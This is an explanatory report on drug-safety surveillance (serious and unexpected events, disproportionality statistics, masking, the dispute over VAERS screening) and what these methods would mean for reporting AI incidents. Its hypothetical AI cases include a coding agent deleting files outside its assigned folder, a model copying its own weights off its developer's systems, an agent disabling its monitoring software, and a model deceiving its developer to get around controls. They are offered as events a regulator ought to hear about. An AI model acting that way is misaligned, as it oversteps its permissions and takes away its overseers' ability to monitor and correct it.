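Suppose a man spends several hours a day for five months talking to a chatbot about his despair, and then kills himself. His sister finds the conversations and reports them. Under drug rules, the case would clearly be serious because he died. The company would have to report it within 15 days, despite his history of depression and even if the labelling carried a general warning about emotional dependence. His death would still be unexpected unless the labelling mentioned fatal cases.

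Under the EU code, a signatory would have 10 days to report the death after learning of it and of its model's involvement, but it would first have to accept that its model may have contributed. Under California's SB 53, the death probably wouldn't have to be reported, because the law covers loss of control and catastrophic risks, not a chatbot agreeing too readily with a desperate man.

Drug rules might also have caught the problem sooner, because they class drug dependence as serious even when the patient is not hospitalized. An equivalent rule for chatbots could treat signs of dependence, such as going without sleep or quitting a job to keep talking, as reportable before anyone dies. It would be hard to separate dependence from heavy but harmless use, as psychiatrists already find with video games.

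Suppose a chatbot tells two people that their chest pain is indigestion. One ignores the advice and goes to hospital, where doctors treat her heart attack. The other stays at home and dies. The chatbot made the same mistake both times, but only the second case is clearly a serious event that resulted from its advice. Sorting reports by outcome therefore makes their track depend a great deal on what users do after getting the advice.

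Drug regulation offers a partial remedy, because the US definition of an adverse event includes any failure of a drug to have its expected effect. A painkiller that doesn't relieve pain is therefore reportable. By analogy, a wrong medical answer from an AI system would be reportable even if nobody acted on it, though on the slow track. Under the 1994 guideline, a lack of effect in a drug for a life-threatening disease is a hazard that may call for rapid notice. A regulator could apply the same idea to AI systems that people use in emergencies. But if a chatbot answered 10 million health questions a day and got 1% wrong, users would have 100,000 errors to report every day, and an agency would have to rely on summaries and samples.

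The third case is the most worrying. A user persuades a model to explain one difficult step in making a chemical weapon, which doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Under the drug definitions this isn't a serious event, because nobody has suffered any of the listed outcomes and the rule on "life-threatening" excludes harm that might have happened. If the developer had already documented that its safeguards sometimes fail in this way, the event might also be expected. Either reason would be enough to put the report on the slow track. But the report would fail the minimum criteria anyway, because there is no identifiable patient.

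The AI laws do little better at covering near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, as do most of the reporting triggers in California's SB 53. SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers can therefore write rules for near misses, but this one wouldn't cover a model that answered a question it should have refused.

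The EMA's list suggests a better approach to the weapon case. A regulator could name a short set of AI events that someone must review after a single report, whatever the outcome:

- A model gives substantial help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
- A model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, to a computer outside its developer's control.
- An AI agent disables the software that monitors it.
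- A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide.

Items on an AI list would need to be rare and hard to explain otherwise, like the strange clots of April 2021. Suicide alone would be a poor entry, because many people kill themselves without talking to a chatbot. A transcript of a chatbot encouraging suicide would be far more distinctive. The list should therefore describe what the system did, as recorded in its logs, whereas the EMA's describes what happened to the patient. The evidence on well-documented drug reports also suggests that a single report with a full log would be worth more than dozens of complaints that something had gone wrong.

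### Who decides what is expected

A drug company doesn't have sole control over its product's labelling, because the FDA approves it and, in Europe, the EMA's safety committee can recommend changes. The closest equivalent for AI is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, abilities and known problems. No regulator approves system cards. If AI rules gave developers longer to report expected failures, a developer could get more time by listing more possible failures in its system card.

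Under rules like those for drugs, an AI company couldn't make failures "expected" just by having its model card list everything that could conceivably go wrong, because "expected" means already observed. A warning that "this model can make mistakes" wouldn't cover a chatbot that tells diabetics to stop taking insulin, because that event is more specific and more severe than the warning. A failure common to all chatbots wouldn't automatically be expected in any one of them. Deaths would stay on the fast track unless the card warned of deaths, which few companies would want to do.

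But a gap would remain for failures that developers see in their own tests. Suppose a system card records that a coding agent deleted files outside its assigned folder in 3 of 1,000 test runs. Six months later, the agent deletes a hospital's appointment system. The developer had already published this behaviour, so it could argue that the event was expected. Drug trials work this way. For a drug not yet on sale, the reference document is the company's brochure for the doctors running the trial, which includes what earlier trials found. For AI, this would put the most honest developers on the slowest track and delay news that a problem had moved from the laboratory into a hospital, which is when a regulator most needs to hear about it. A sensible rule would treat a failure as expected only if it had already been seen in ordinary use.

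Frequent updates create a further problem, because a developer may change a model several times in one year, while a drug stays chemically the same for years. If every update counted as a new product, every failure would be unexpected again with each release. If updates didn't count, a card written for an old version could cover a model that behaves quite differently. Under the 1994 guideline, whether a reaction is expected can depend on the drug's form and use. On that principle, a failure listed for a chatbot would be unexpected when the same model works as an agent with access to a hospital's records.

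Regulators could avoid most of these arguments by copying the EU's drug deadlines, which depend only on seriousness. This would mean more urgent reports about familiar problems, but EudraVigilance already handles the drug reports sent under these deadlines, and there have so far been far fewer serious AI incidents. Staff could still use expectedness to decide which reports to read first, as long as it didn't affect which ones developers had to send.

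## Disproportionality analysis: finding a pattern among reports

Sorting reports by outcome helps staff decide which ones to read first, but it doesn't help with harms that look ordinary in a single report. People who take no medicine also get rashes, headaches and liver damage, so one report of liver injury gives a reviewer little reason to suspect the drug. The reviewer should become more suspicious if liver injury makes up a larger share of that drug's reports than of reports about other drugs.

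A simple count of reports can't show whether an event is unusually common with a drug, because a drug with 50 million users will collect more reports of almost everything than a drug with 50,000. Dividing by the number of users would help, but the reports don't contain that number. Disproportionality analysis instead compares how often an event appears among one product's reports with how often it appears among all other reports in the database.

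The idea dates from the 1970s, and researchers first applied it in 1992, according to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025). Drug safety organisations began using it for routine screening in the late 1990s.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports. Drug X appears in 1,000 of them, and 20 of those mention liver injury. Of the other 99,000 reports, 380 mention liver injury.

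| | Liver injury | No liver injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 380 (c) | 98,620 (d) | 99,000 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one proportion by the other:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.00384 ≈ 5.2

The reporting odds ratio (ROR), the commonest measure, does the same with odds, meaning the number of reports with the event divided by the number without it:

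ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (20/980) / (380/98,620) ≈ 5.3

The two results are close because liver injury is rare in both rows. They differ more when an event appears in a large share of the reports. If half of drug X's reports and a tenth of the others mentioned liver injury, the PRR would be 5 and the ROR 9.

With only 20 reports, chance matters. Drug X could easily have had 14 or 27, so analysts put a 95% interval around the ratio. Messova, Sanbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products*, give the usual formula:

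exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here the square root is 0.232, and nearly all of it comes from 1/a, because a is the smallest cell. The natural logarithm of 5.3 is 1.667. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.232 from that logarithm, then exponentiating, gives an interval of about 3.4 to 8.3. The interval doesn't include 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The interval around a ratio often matters more than the ratio itself. Messova and colleagues compared COVID-19 vaccine reports with reports on older vaccines and found an ROR of 10.5 for autoimmune skin conditions, with an interval of 2.5 to 43.9. The ROR for autoimmune conditions of the nervous system was only 1.6, but it was far more certain, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.3.

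An ROR of 5.3 doesn't mean that drug X multiplies the risk of liver injury by 5.3, because the table includes almost no one who took a drug and felt fine. The comparison also assumes that people report liver injury about as readily after drug X as after other drugs. A high ratio is a statistical flag, and it becomes a signal only when a reviewer has looked at the reports and other evidence and thinks the link is worth investigating.

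### Why one report never raises a flag

Ratios are unstable when the numbers are small. Suppose a rarely used drug would be expected to have 0.01 reports of a rare event, based on the rest of the database. A single report then gives a ratio of 100. This happens constantly, because a table of every drug against every event has millions of cells, most of them containing 0 or 1. A list ranked by raw ratio would have hundreds of lone reports at the top.

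Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls ratios based on very few reports towards "no difference". The simplest version is the information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses to screen VigiBase. It starts from the number of reports one would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other:

expected = (reports on the drug × reports of the event) / all reports = (1,000 × 400) / 100,000 = 4

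IC = log2[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log2(20.5 / 4.5) ≈ 2.2

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports equals the number expected, and each additional point represents a doubling of the adjusted ratio of observed to expected reports. Adding the halves lowers drug X's ratio only slightly, from 20/4, or 5, to 20.5/4.5, or about 4.6. It lowers the lone report's ratio much more, from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9, which gives an IC of 1.6.

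That still looks high until one works out the interval. Its limits come from a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve that takes only positive values, with shape observed + 0.5 and rate expected + 0.5. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, uses an approximation that works on a pocket calculator:

lower limit ≈ IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^−0.5 − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^−1.5

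For drug X this gives a lower limit of 1.4, well above zero. For the lone report it gives −2.2. A smaller expected number wouldn't bring the lone report's limit above zero, because the 0.5 added to the expected number keeps the bottom of the fraction from falling below 0.5. No event with fewer than three reports can have a lower limit above zero, and three are enough only if the expected number is below about 0.34. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a program that does this calculation, states that more than three reports are needed, but by its own formula exactly three can be enough.

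### The gamma-Poisson method

The IC adds one half to every cell in every database. The statistician William DuMouchel instead proposed a method that learns from the data how much to shrink, in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). He tried it on the FDA's database of spontaneous reports, and the FDA later used versions of it to screen its reports. Canida and Ihrie, two FDA staff who wrote a free program for the method, set out its steps in *openEBGM* (2017).

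1. For each drug and event, count the reports, n, and work out the expected number, E, as above.
2. Assume that n varies by chance around λ × E, where λ is the pair's true ratio. (The chance variation follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.)
3. Assume that the λs of all the pairs in the database come from a mixture of two gamma curves. In practice one curve usually covers ordinary pairs, with ratios near 1, and the other covers the few pairs with high ratios. A computer finds the mixture that fits the whole table best.
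4. Update the mixture for each pair, using that pair's own n and E.

In symbols, the mixture before and after the update is:

before: λ ~ P × Gamma(α1, β1) + (1 − P) × Gamma(α2, β2)

after: λ ~ Q × Gamma(α1 + n, β1 + E) + (1 − Q) × Gamma(α2 + n, β2 + E)

P is the share of pairs that belong to the first curve, and Q is the probability that this particular pair does, given its count. The average of a gamma curve is its first number divided by its second, so the average of the first curve changes from α1/β1 to (α1 + n)/(β1 + E). The result depends mostly on the database as a whole when n and E are small, and approaches the raw ratio n/E as they grow.

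The example in the program's manual, openEBGM (2023), uses 17,189 pairs of products and events from FDA reports on products such as dietary supplements. The fitted curves have averages of about 8.1 and 1.1, and 6.5% of pairs belong to the high one. One pair, "cardiac function test" and a product listed as "11 unspecified vitamins", appears in a single report and has a raw ratio of 3,356. After the update, the pair has a 35% probability of belonging to the high curve, and its score, the geometric mean of the updated mixture, is 2.6. The 5th percentile, which analysts use as a cautious lower limit, is 0.5.

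Real clusters still have high ratios after shrinkage. Reumofan Plus, a supplement, had 16 reports of weight gain against an expected 0.4. Its raw ratio of 39 shrinks only to 23, and its 5th percentile is nearly 16. Of the 17,189 pairs, 131 (less than 1%) had a 5th percentile of at least 2.

The table below applies all four measures to drug X. It uses the conventional thresholds listed in *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a study of multiple sclerosis drugs. The gamma-Poisson score uses the curves from the supplement data, so it would be somewhat different with curves from a drug database.

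| Measure | Drug X and liver injury | Usual threshold for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | 5.2 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared of at least 4 (drug X has about 65) |
| Reporting odds ratio | 5.3 (3.4 to 8.3) | Lower limit above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| Information component | 2.2 (1.5 to 2.8) | Lower limit above 0 |
| Gamma-Poisson score | 4.6 (5th percentile 2.9) | 5th percentile above 2 |

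Drug X passes all four easily. The measures give different results mainly for pairs with few reports. Canida and Ihrie cite a comparison in which the PRR found more real side effects than DuMouchel's method but also raised more false alarms.

### Choosing the comparison

The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from deciding what belongs in each cell. Fusaroli and colleagues show this with nearly 40 million VigiBase reports. Finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates and hair loss, had 59 reports of breast cancer against an expected 47, which isn't enough for a flag. But most people who take finasteride are men, who rarely get breast cancer. Among men alone, there were 47 reports against an expected 1. (Registry studies disagree about whether the drug is to blame.)

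The analysis can also make a drug look more harmful than it is. Insulin had 167 reports of stroke against an expected 114. Diabetes itself makes strokes more likely, and when the researchers looked only at reports that mentioned treatment for diabetes, they found 81 against an expected 166. The strongest association in the whole set was between lanadelumab and the hereditary swelling disease it treats, with 1,707 reports against an expected 0.6, because people had recorded the reason for the treatment as a side effect.

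The choice of medical term matters just as much. Tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, can weaken the body's defences. A search for the single term "respiratory tract infection" finds 3 reports against an expected 2. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis gives 109 against 83, and counting all infections gives 659 against 304. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, the excess appears only under a narrower term. "Peripheral neuropathy", or damage to the nerves outside the brain and spine, had 1 report against an expected 9, while Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare form of such damage, had 3 against an expected 0.1. No single level of detail works for every harm, so analysts have to try several.

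Product names cause similar problems. The software Canida and Ihrie describe treats "drug1", "Drug1" and "DRUG1" as three products. Messova and colleagues built their comparison group partly by searching product names for "vaccine", "vax" and "toxoid". They checked the 2,817 reports this produced and found that 206 didn't belong, including 147 that weren't about vaccines.

Even a careful analysis can miss a side effect that doctors can see. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified the signal anyway in 2009, from 16 good reports. In four of them the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient took the drug again.

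### How often the flags are right

To test a screening method, researchers need a list of drug-reaction pairs for which they already know whether the drug causes the reaction. There is no agreed list, and researchers have made their own. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* describes these lists, which range from fewer than 150 pairs to more than 140,000.

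The clearest results come from *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). It tested the ROR and the IC in about 21 million VigiBase reports, using 165 true pairs, in which the drug causes the event, and 234 false ones. The events were kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the gut. The ROR missed 35.7% of the true pairs and flagged 7.3% of the false ones. The IC missed 36.4% and flagged 6.8%, so the choice between them made little difference.

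The choice of reports mattered much more. Khouri and colleagues ran seven versions of each analysis, and these are five of the results for the ROR:

| Reports in the analysis | True pairs missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reports that name the drug as a suspect | 35.7% | 7.3% |
| US reports only | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| Drugs from the same therapeutic area only | 52.1% | 16.6% |
| First five years after approval only | 60.0% | 3.4% |
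| Also counting drugs the patient happened to be taking | 24.2% | 37.6% |

For nearly 60% of the pairs, at least one version raised a flag and at least one didn't, so researchers who wanted a particular answer could often find a defensible analysis that gave it. Khouri and colleagues use agreement among the versions to test a flag. True pairs raised a flag in a median of five of the seven versions and false pairs in none, so a flag that appears under most reasonable analysis choices deserves more trust.

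Other evaluations also found that the choice of statistic matters little. In 2013 Harpaz and colleagues tested the same list on an FDA database of about 5 million reports, and the ROR was again better at not flagging false pairs than at flagging true ones. Results were worse overall than in VigiBase, perhaps because the database was smaller. A European project described in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concluded that regulators can choose whichever statistic is convenient, and should set the threshold according to how early they want to detect problems and how many flags they can check. It also found that analysing age groups and countries separately works better than adjusting for them in one combined figure.

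These tests probably overstate the method's accuracy. The true pairs were already well known, and doctors are more likely to report a side effect they have read about. The lists also contain a far higher share of true pairs than a real database does. In the list Khouri and colleagues used, 41% of the pairs were true. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs were true, the ROR would flag about 64 of them and about 720 of the 9,900 false ones, so roughly 8% of the flags would be right.

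The European figures suggest that few flags pass review. Of the European Medicines Agency's 1,201 potential signals from 2025, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and 27% from scientific journals.

| What happened to the 1,201 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without further action | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review at the end of the year | 175 | 14.6% |
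| Sent to the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The share of raw statistical flags that survive review must be even smaller, because staff had already picked these 1,201 for a detailed look. Of the 60 signals the committee assessed that year, 26 had led to new wording in the product information by the end of December, 12 needed only routine monitoring and 21 were still open. One, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a full European review. A much less serious signal led the committee to add eyelash growth to the product information for a lung cancer drug.

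Drug companies did worse when they searched the same database. In a pilot scheme, they sent regulators 61 signals between February 2018 and the end of 2025. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has now ended the scheme.

A 3% yield can be acceptable because the method is meant to show a few dozen experts where to look among millions of reports, and closing a false flag takes a few hours of their time. But at that yield, a flag by itself is weak evidence, which becomes a problem when people outside the regulator publish flags as findings.

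### Published flags and the READUS-PV guideline

FAERS is public and the formulas are simple, so anyone can produce a disproportionality study quickly. Fusaroli and colleagues describe an "explosion" of papers that draw conclusions about cause from this method alone, and they think large language models have added to it.

More than 75% of published disproportionality analyses left out details that a reader would need to repeat the analysis, and more than two thirds overstated or misread their results. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) gives these figures and presents READUS-PV, a checklist written with 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators. It has 32 recommendations for the main text of a paper and 12 for the abstract. Under the checklist, authors should name the database, justify how they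 grouped drugs and events, state the threshold for a flag, and report every result with intervals. They should also say that the method can't prove cause or measure how common a side effect is.

The checklist governs how researchers describe a study, and its developers say it isn't a tool for judging whether a flag is a real safety signal. In their reply, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025), staff of the drug company Takeda welcome the guideline but argue that even a perfectly reported analysis has all the faults of its data. Clearer reporting wouldn't have corrected early analyses that found more reports than expected of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for high cholesterol. An FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increase in risk.

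They also object to calling disproportionality analysis a "study design" or the other reports a "comparator" because both terms suggest a controlled experiment. They want regulators to lead a group that would set standards for checking signals and for deciding which parts of the process should be public.

The two sides agree on most of the science, including that a flag needs a review of individual cases and other evidence before anyone treats it as a warning. They disagree about whether outsiders should publish flags that haven't had this review. Although Takeda has an obvious interest in fewer public alarms about medicines, its staff are right that transparency can't repair the method. The results of Khouri and colleagues support them, since an honest author can report one reasonable analysis in full without knowing that six others would have given different results. But the statin scare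 ended because researchers investigated it, which is a reason to do more follow-up, and that doesn't require publishing less.

### A table for AI

Suppose a national reporting system receives 10,000 reports about four AI assistants in a year, each report describing one harm. The numbers below are invented.

| | Wrong medical advice | Encouraged self-harm | Deleted files without permission | Other | Total |
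|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 420 | 18 | 12 | 5,550 | 6,000 |
| Model B | 180 | 7 | 6 | 2,307 | 2,500 |
| Model C | 60 | 3 | 14 | 923 | 1,000 |
| Model D | 90 | 2 | 0 | 408 | 500 |
| Total | 750 | 30 | 32 | 9,188 | 10,000 |

Models A and C have similar numbers of reports about deleted files, 12 and 14, but C has a sixth as many reports overall. C's expected number of deleted-file reports is 1,000 × 32/10,000, or 3.2. The ROR is about 7.1, with an interval of 3.5 to 14.3, and the IC is 2.0. An analyst would flag the pattern at once and ask C's developer for the logs.

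Model A has 18 of the 30 reports about self-harm, which is also its expected number. A newspaper might well call it the most dangerous assistant because of its raw count, but ranking models that way mostly ranks them by popularity.

Model D has an ROR of 2.9 for wrong medical advice, which is also a flag. But if D is sold as a health assistant, nearly all its users ask it medical questions, and the result resembles the one for insulin and strokes. A fairer comparison would include only reports about medical conversations, so the report form would have to record what the person was using the system for.

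To produce even this small table, a reporting system would need three things.

**A shared dictionary of harms.** The 14 reports about model C might describe "lost data", "a wiped folder", "an agent that ignored my instructions" and "a broken website". If coders put them under seven headings with two reports each, no heading could be flagged, because the IC needs at least three reports. If they put everything under "agent error", the 14 reports could go unnoticed among hundreds of complaints about slow or clumsy agents. The drug examples suggest that the dictionary needs narrow terms grouped into broader ones, as in MedDRA, so that analysts can test both. It also needs separate fields for what the system did and what happened to the person. Otherwise a report that someone asked a chatbot about depression might be recorded as the chatbot causing it, the same kind of error that occurred with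 lanadelumab.

The database has to store each product's exact version and the family it belongs to, and analysts have to run the numbers at both levels. Suppose C's developer released seven versions during the year, and each accounts for two of the deletions. If the database treats every version as a new product, C is no longer flagged. But if all 14 deletions came from one version with 150 reports in total, the expected number for that version is 0.48. It then has 29 times as many deletion reports as expected, and the developer knows which update to examine.

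The FDA's supplement data have no family name to group related products. Of the 131 flagged pairs, at least 53 belong to five products whose names all begin with "Hydroxycut", but the software treats them as unrelated. Drug regulators put a great deal of effort into identifying products. The EU's product dictionary held 1,434,187 entries at the end of 2025, and European Medicines Agency staff recoded more than 84,000 product and substance names in reports that year. AI products would be harder to identify, because another company may sell the same model under its own name, with its own instructions and tools. Users often don't know which model they are talking to, let alone which version. The app could attach this information to a report automatically if the law required it.

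**Enough comparable products.** The public website for EudraVigilance covers 4,525 active substances. If one of them damages the liver, its reports stand out against those for thousands of others. The table for AI has four rows, and model A accounts for 60% of the reports. The expected number for A includes A's own reports, so the ratio of observed to expected can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, even if every report of a harm involves A. The gamma-Poisson method would therefore almost never flag model A at its usual threshold of 2. The ROR avoids this problem by leaving A out of the comparison group, but the other models have only 4,000 reports in total.

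Existing AI data are already lopsided in this way, with two products accounting for most of the FDA's reports on AI medical devices.

Models also resemble one another much more than drugs do, because developers train them on similar data by similar methods. The method detects differences between products, so it can't find a fault they all share. If all four assistants agree too readily with people who are suicidal, each will have about the expected number of reports and none will stand out. Analysts could add reports on search engines and other ordinary software to the table as a background, or watch whether a harm's share of all reports rises from month to month. Comparing only similar systems, such as coding agents with other coding agents, would be fairer in some ways, but when Khouri and colleagues tried the narrower comparison on drugs, the ROR did worse on both counts.

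Reports also take time to accumulate. In the same tests, the ROR missed 60% of the true pairs when it used only reports from a drug's first five years, and more than half of all the pairs had fewer than three reports in that period. Many AI models are replaced within a year. Popular chatbots might still collect enough reports because they have hundreds of millions of users, but a specialised system used in a few hospitals probably wouldn't.

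News-based collections are too small for this kind of analysis. The AI Incident Database held 547 incidents in September 2023, counting several articles about the same event as one incident. There are hundreds of systems and dozens of harms, so most combinations of system and harm would have 0 or 1 incidents.

Drug-style statistics could therefore work for common harms from a few very popular systems, given a good dictionary and reliable version numbers. They are no use for a single report that a model helped someone make a weapon. The lower limit of that report's score would be at most about −2.2, the same as for a single report of a headache.

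## When routine reports hide or imitate a signal

Disproportionality analysis compares how often a harm is reported for one product with how often it is reported for everything else in the database. Many reports of the same harm for other products can therefore push a real excess below the threshold, which statisticians call masking. Publicity can have the opposite effect, making a harm look more common when only the reporting has changed.

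### How one product masks another

In the last section's example, Drug X appeared in 1,000 of 100,000 reports. Twenty of the 1,000 mentioned liver injury, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) was about 5.3. Suppose a new vaccine adds another 100,000 reports, 4,000 of them about liver injury.

| | Liver injury | No liver injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| New vaccine | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
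| All other products | 380 | 98,620 | 99,000 |
| Total | 4,400 | 195,600 | 200,000 |

ROR for drug X = (20/980) / (4,380/194,620) ≈ 0.9

The interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4, so drug X is no longer flagged. The drug is as dangerous as before, and the same 20 people reported it. But liver injury's share of the reports on other products has risen from 0.4% to 2.2%. Switching to another measure doesn't restore the flag, because the measures all use much the same background. Drug X's information component, for instance, falls from 2.2 to −0.1.

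The new vaccine's own signal is easy to see, with an ROR of 10.4. Signals are harder to detect when two new products share a side effect. If the vaccine were instead two brands, each with 50,000 reports and 2,000 liver injuries, liver injury would still be about ten times as common in reports on either brand as in reports on older products. But the expected number for each brand would be 50,000 × 4,400/200,000, or 1,100, so the ratio of observed to expected reports would be only 1.8. The gamma-Poisson method usually flags only ratios above 2, so it would miss both brands. The ROR leaves a brand's own reports out of the comparison group, so it would be 2.6, which is still a flag but a much weaker one.

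The limit shown in the last section for one dominant chatbot also applies to groups of products. If several products cause a harm equally often and together make up more than half of all reports, the ratio of observed to expected reports of that harm can't reach 2 for any of them, however many people report it.

### How common masking is, and what analysts can recover

The main study of masking among COVID-19 vaccine reports is by Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2022). *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* (Bizimungu, Sabbe and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as finding that masking is rare among all possible pairs of products and events but much more likely for these vaccines. This is to be expected, since few products ever make up a large share of the reports in a database.

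Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, studied how the surge in vaccine reports affected signal detection for other medicines. They used data from VigiBase, FAERS and Japan's national database up to the end of 2021. In VigiBase, 49.2% of the 2021 reports named only COVID-19 vaccines. For each adverse event, they counted the drugs flagged as signals, then deleted the vaccine-only reports and counted again.

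| Event | Drugs flagged, all reports | Drugs flagged, vaccine-only reports removed | Share of flags hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 221 | 387 | 42.9% |
| Myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) | 190 | 280 | 32.1% |
| Facial paralysis | 257 | 343 | 25.1% |
| Guillain–Barré syndrome | 264 | 288 | 8.3% |

These four events come from a group of 35 whose share of reports at least tripled between 2020 and 2021, so they are among the worst affected. It also isn't known how many of the 90 extra drugs flagged for myocarditis cause it, and most flags fail review.

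FAERS hardly changed, because the FDA collects vaccine reports separately in VAERS. This is a good reason to calculate ratios separately for very different kinds of product, even now that the FDA displays drug and vaccine reports on one platform.

Deleting reports works only if the analyst knows which product is masking the signal. Regression doesn't require this, because it gives every product its own effect on the odds that a report mentions liver injury and estimates all the effects together. For the table above, it would estimate that the new vaccine multiplies the odds by about 10.8 and drug X by 5.3, the same ratio drug X had before the vaccine arrived. Regression also handles reports that name several products, which deletion treats crudely. DuMouchel, who devised the gamma-Poisson method, later combined it with a regression of this kind. Harpaz and colleagues applied the combined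 method to COVID-19 vaccine reports and found hundreds of additional flags.

Without a correction of this sort, a missing flag is hard to interpret. Bizimungu and colleagues, mostly from the Belgian medicines regulator, describe a suspicion that AstraZeneca's vaccine caused the body to reject transplanted corneas. COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 36 of the 148 rejection reports in EudraVigilance, but there was no disproportionality. There might have been no link, or the roughly 1.7 million COVID-19 vaccine reports added to the database in one year might have hidden it. The assessors read 18 individual cases and judged 15 of them possibly and 3 probably due to the vaccine. A comparison with the number of rejections expected by chance found no excess, though it relied on shaky assumptions. The European safety committee decided the evidence didn't support a causal link, and did not add a warning.

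### The dispute over VAERS

The CDC and the FDA planned to screen VAERS for problems with the COVID-19 vaccines, the CDC with proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) and the FDA with DuMouchel's original method. The FDA's scores compared reports within the same year, and most VAERS reports in 2021 were about COVID-19 vaccines. Given the limit above, a side effect that all of these vaccines caused equally often could not have passed the FDA's threshold.

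Ana Szarfman, a medical officer in the FDA's drug centre, was lead author of the 2002 paper that brought DuMouchel's method into the agency. On 1 March 2021 she warned Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, that the method would mask signals. On 26 March she sent senior officials results from DuMouchel's newer method. According to *Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson* (Johnson, 2026), the results included "49 examples of extreme masking" and about 25 statistically significant flags, among them sudden cardiac death, Bell's palsy (a weakness of one side of the face) and pulmonary infarction, in which part of a lung dies for lack of blood.

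Her superiors objected to this. An official in the vaccine centre asked her to "hold off" on further analyses. In September Marks told the head of the drug centre that Szarfman had been asked to "cease and desist". Marks called the work a distraction and said it could "create erroneous conflicts that feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric".

On 29 April 2026, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Republican Ron Johnson, released an interim report titled *Unmasked*, with about 600 pages of records. It alleges that officials deliberately kept the older method because it hid signals, ignored several analyses that Szarfman sent them in 2021, and avoided leaving a paper trail. One senior FDA official had written about the masking problem that there were "many considerations not suited to email". Johnson calls all this "an obvious cover-up".

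A second charge is that the CDC did not run its own screening until 2022, more than a year after vaccination began. The investigative journalist David Willman reported this in *The BMJ* in September 2026. StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026), a summary of his investigation, says that the CDC's check then flagged myocarditis, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears for 13 weeks in a row. The FDA's method flagged none of them in that period. The CDC had pooled the Pfizer and Moderna reports and compared them with reports on other vaccines, which removes most of the masking and needs no special software.

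Officials did not dispute the statistics. In an October 2023 email, Narayan Nair of the FDA told CDC colleagues that the agency had known about the limitation before and during the pandemic. He said staff had been unwilling to use a "brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation, and had kept a method with a long record. Wiseman (2026), a critic of the vaccines, replies in the testimony *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions* that the correction was available in software the FDA already used.

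Papers on vaccine safety have been inconsistent in disclosing masking. In September 2021 an FDA official, David Menschik, pressed for clear wording about it in a paper on the first six months of vaccination. The preprint included a warning, but the version in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* omitted both the warning and any mention of the FDA's method. In a 2024 paper on ringing in the ears, regulators described the problem openly.

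*Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026) quotes Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccinologist at the University of Auckland, who finds the investigation's questions legitimate and concerning. If regulators understood the flaw and still discouraged scientists from trying alternatives, she says, that "deserves serious scrutiny". But one failed method doesn't mean the wider safety system collapsed. *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative* (Gorski, 2026) is much more hostile to the article.

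The most detailed reply is the *Fauci hearing fact-check* on the website of Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist. It accepts that Szarfman was right about masking, and that the treatment of her work and the CDC's missing check were failures. It also notes that Szarfman is one of the Harpaz study's eight authors, and that six of the others work for Oracle, which sells the software the study recommends. The fact-check says that the 49 examples rest on records that aren't public, although the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing page, *Unmasked* (2026), lists a file with that title among its released documents.

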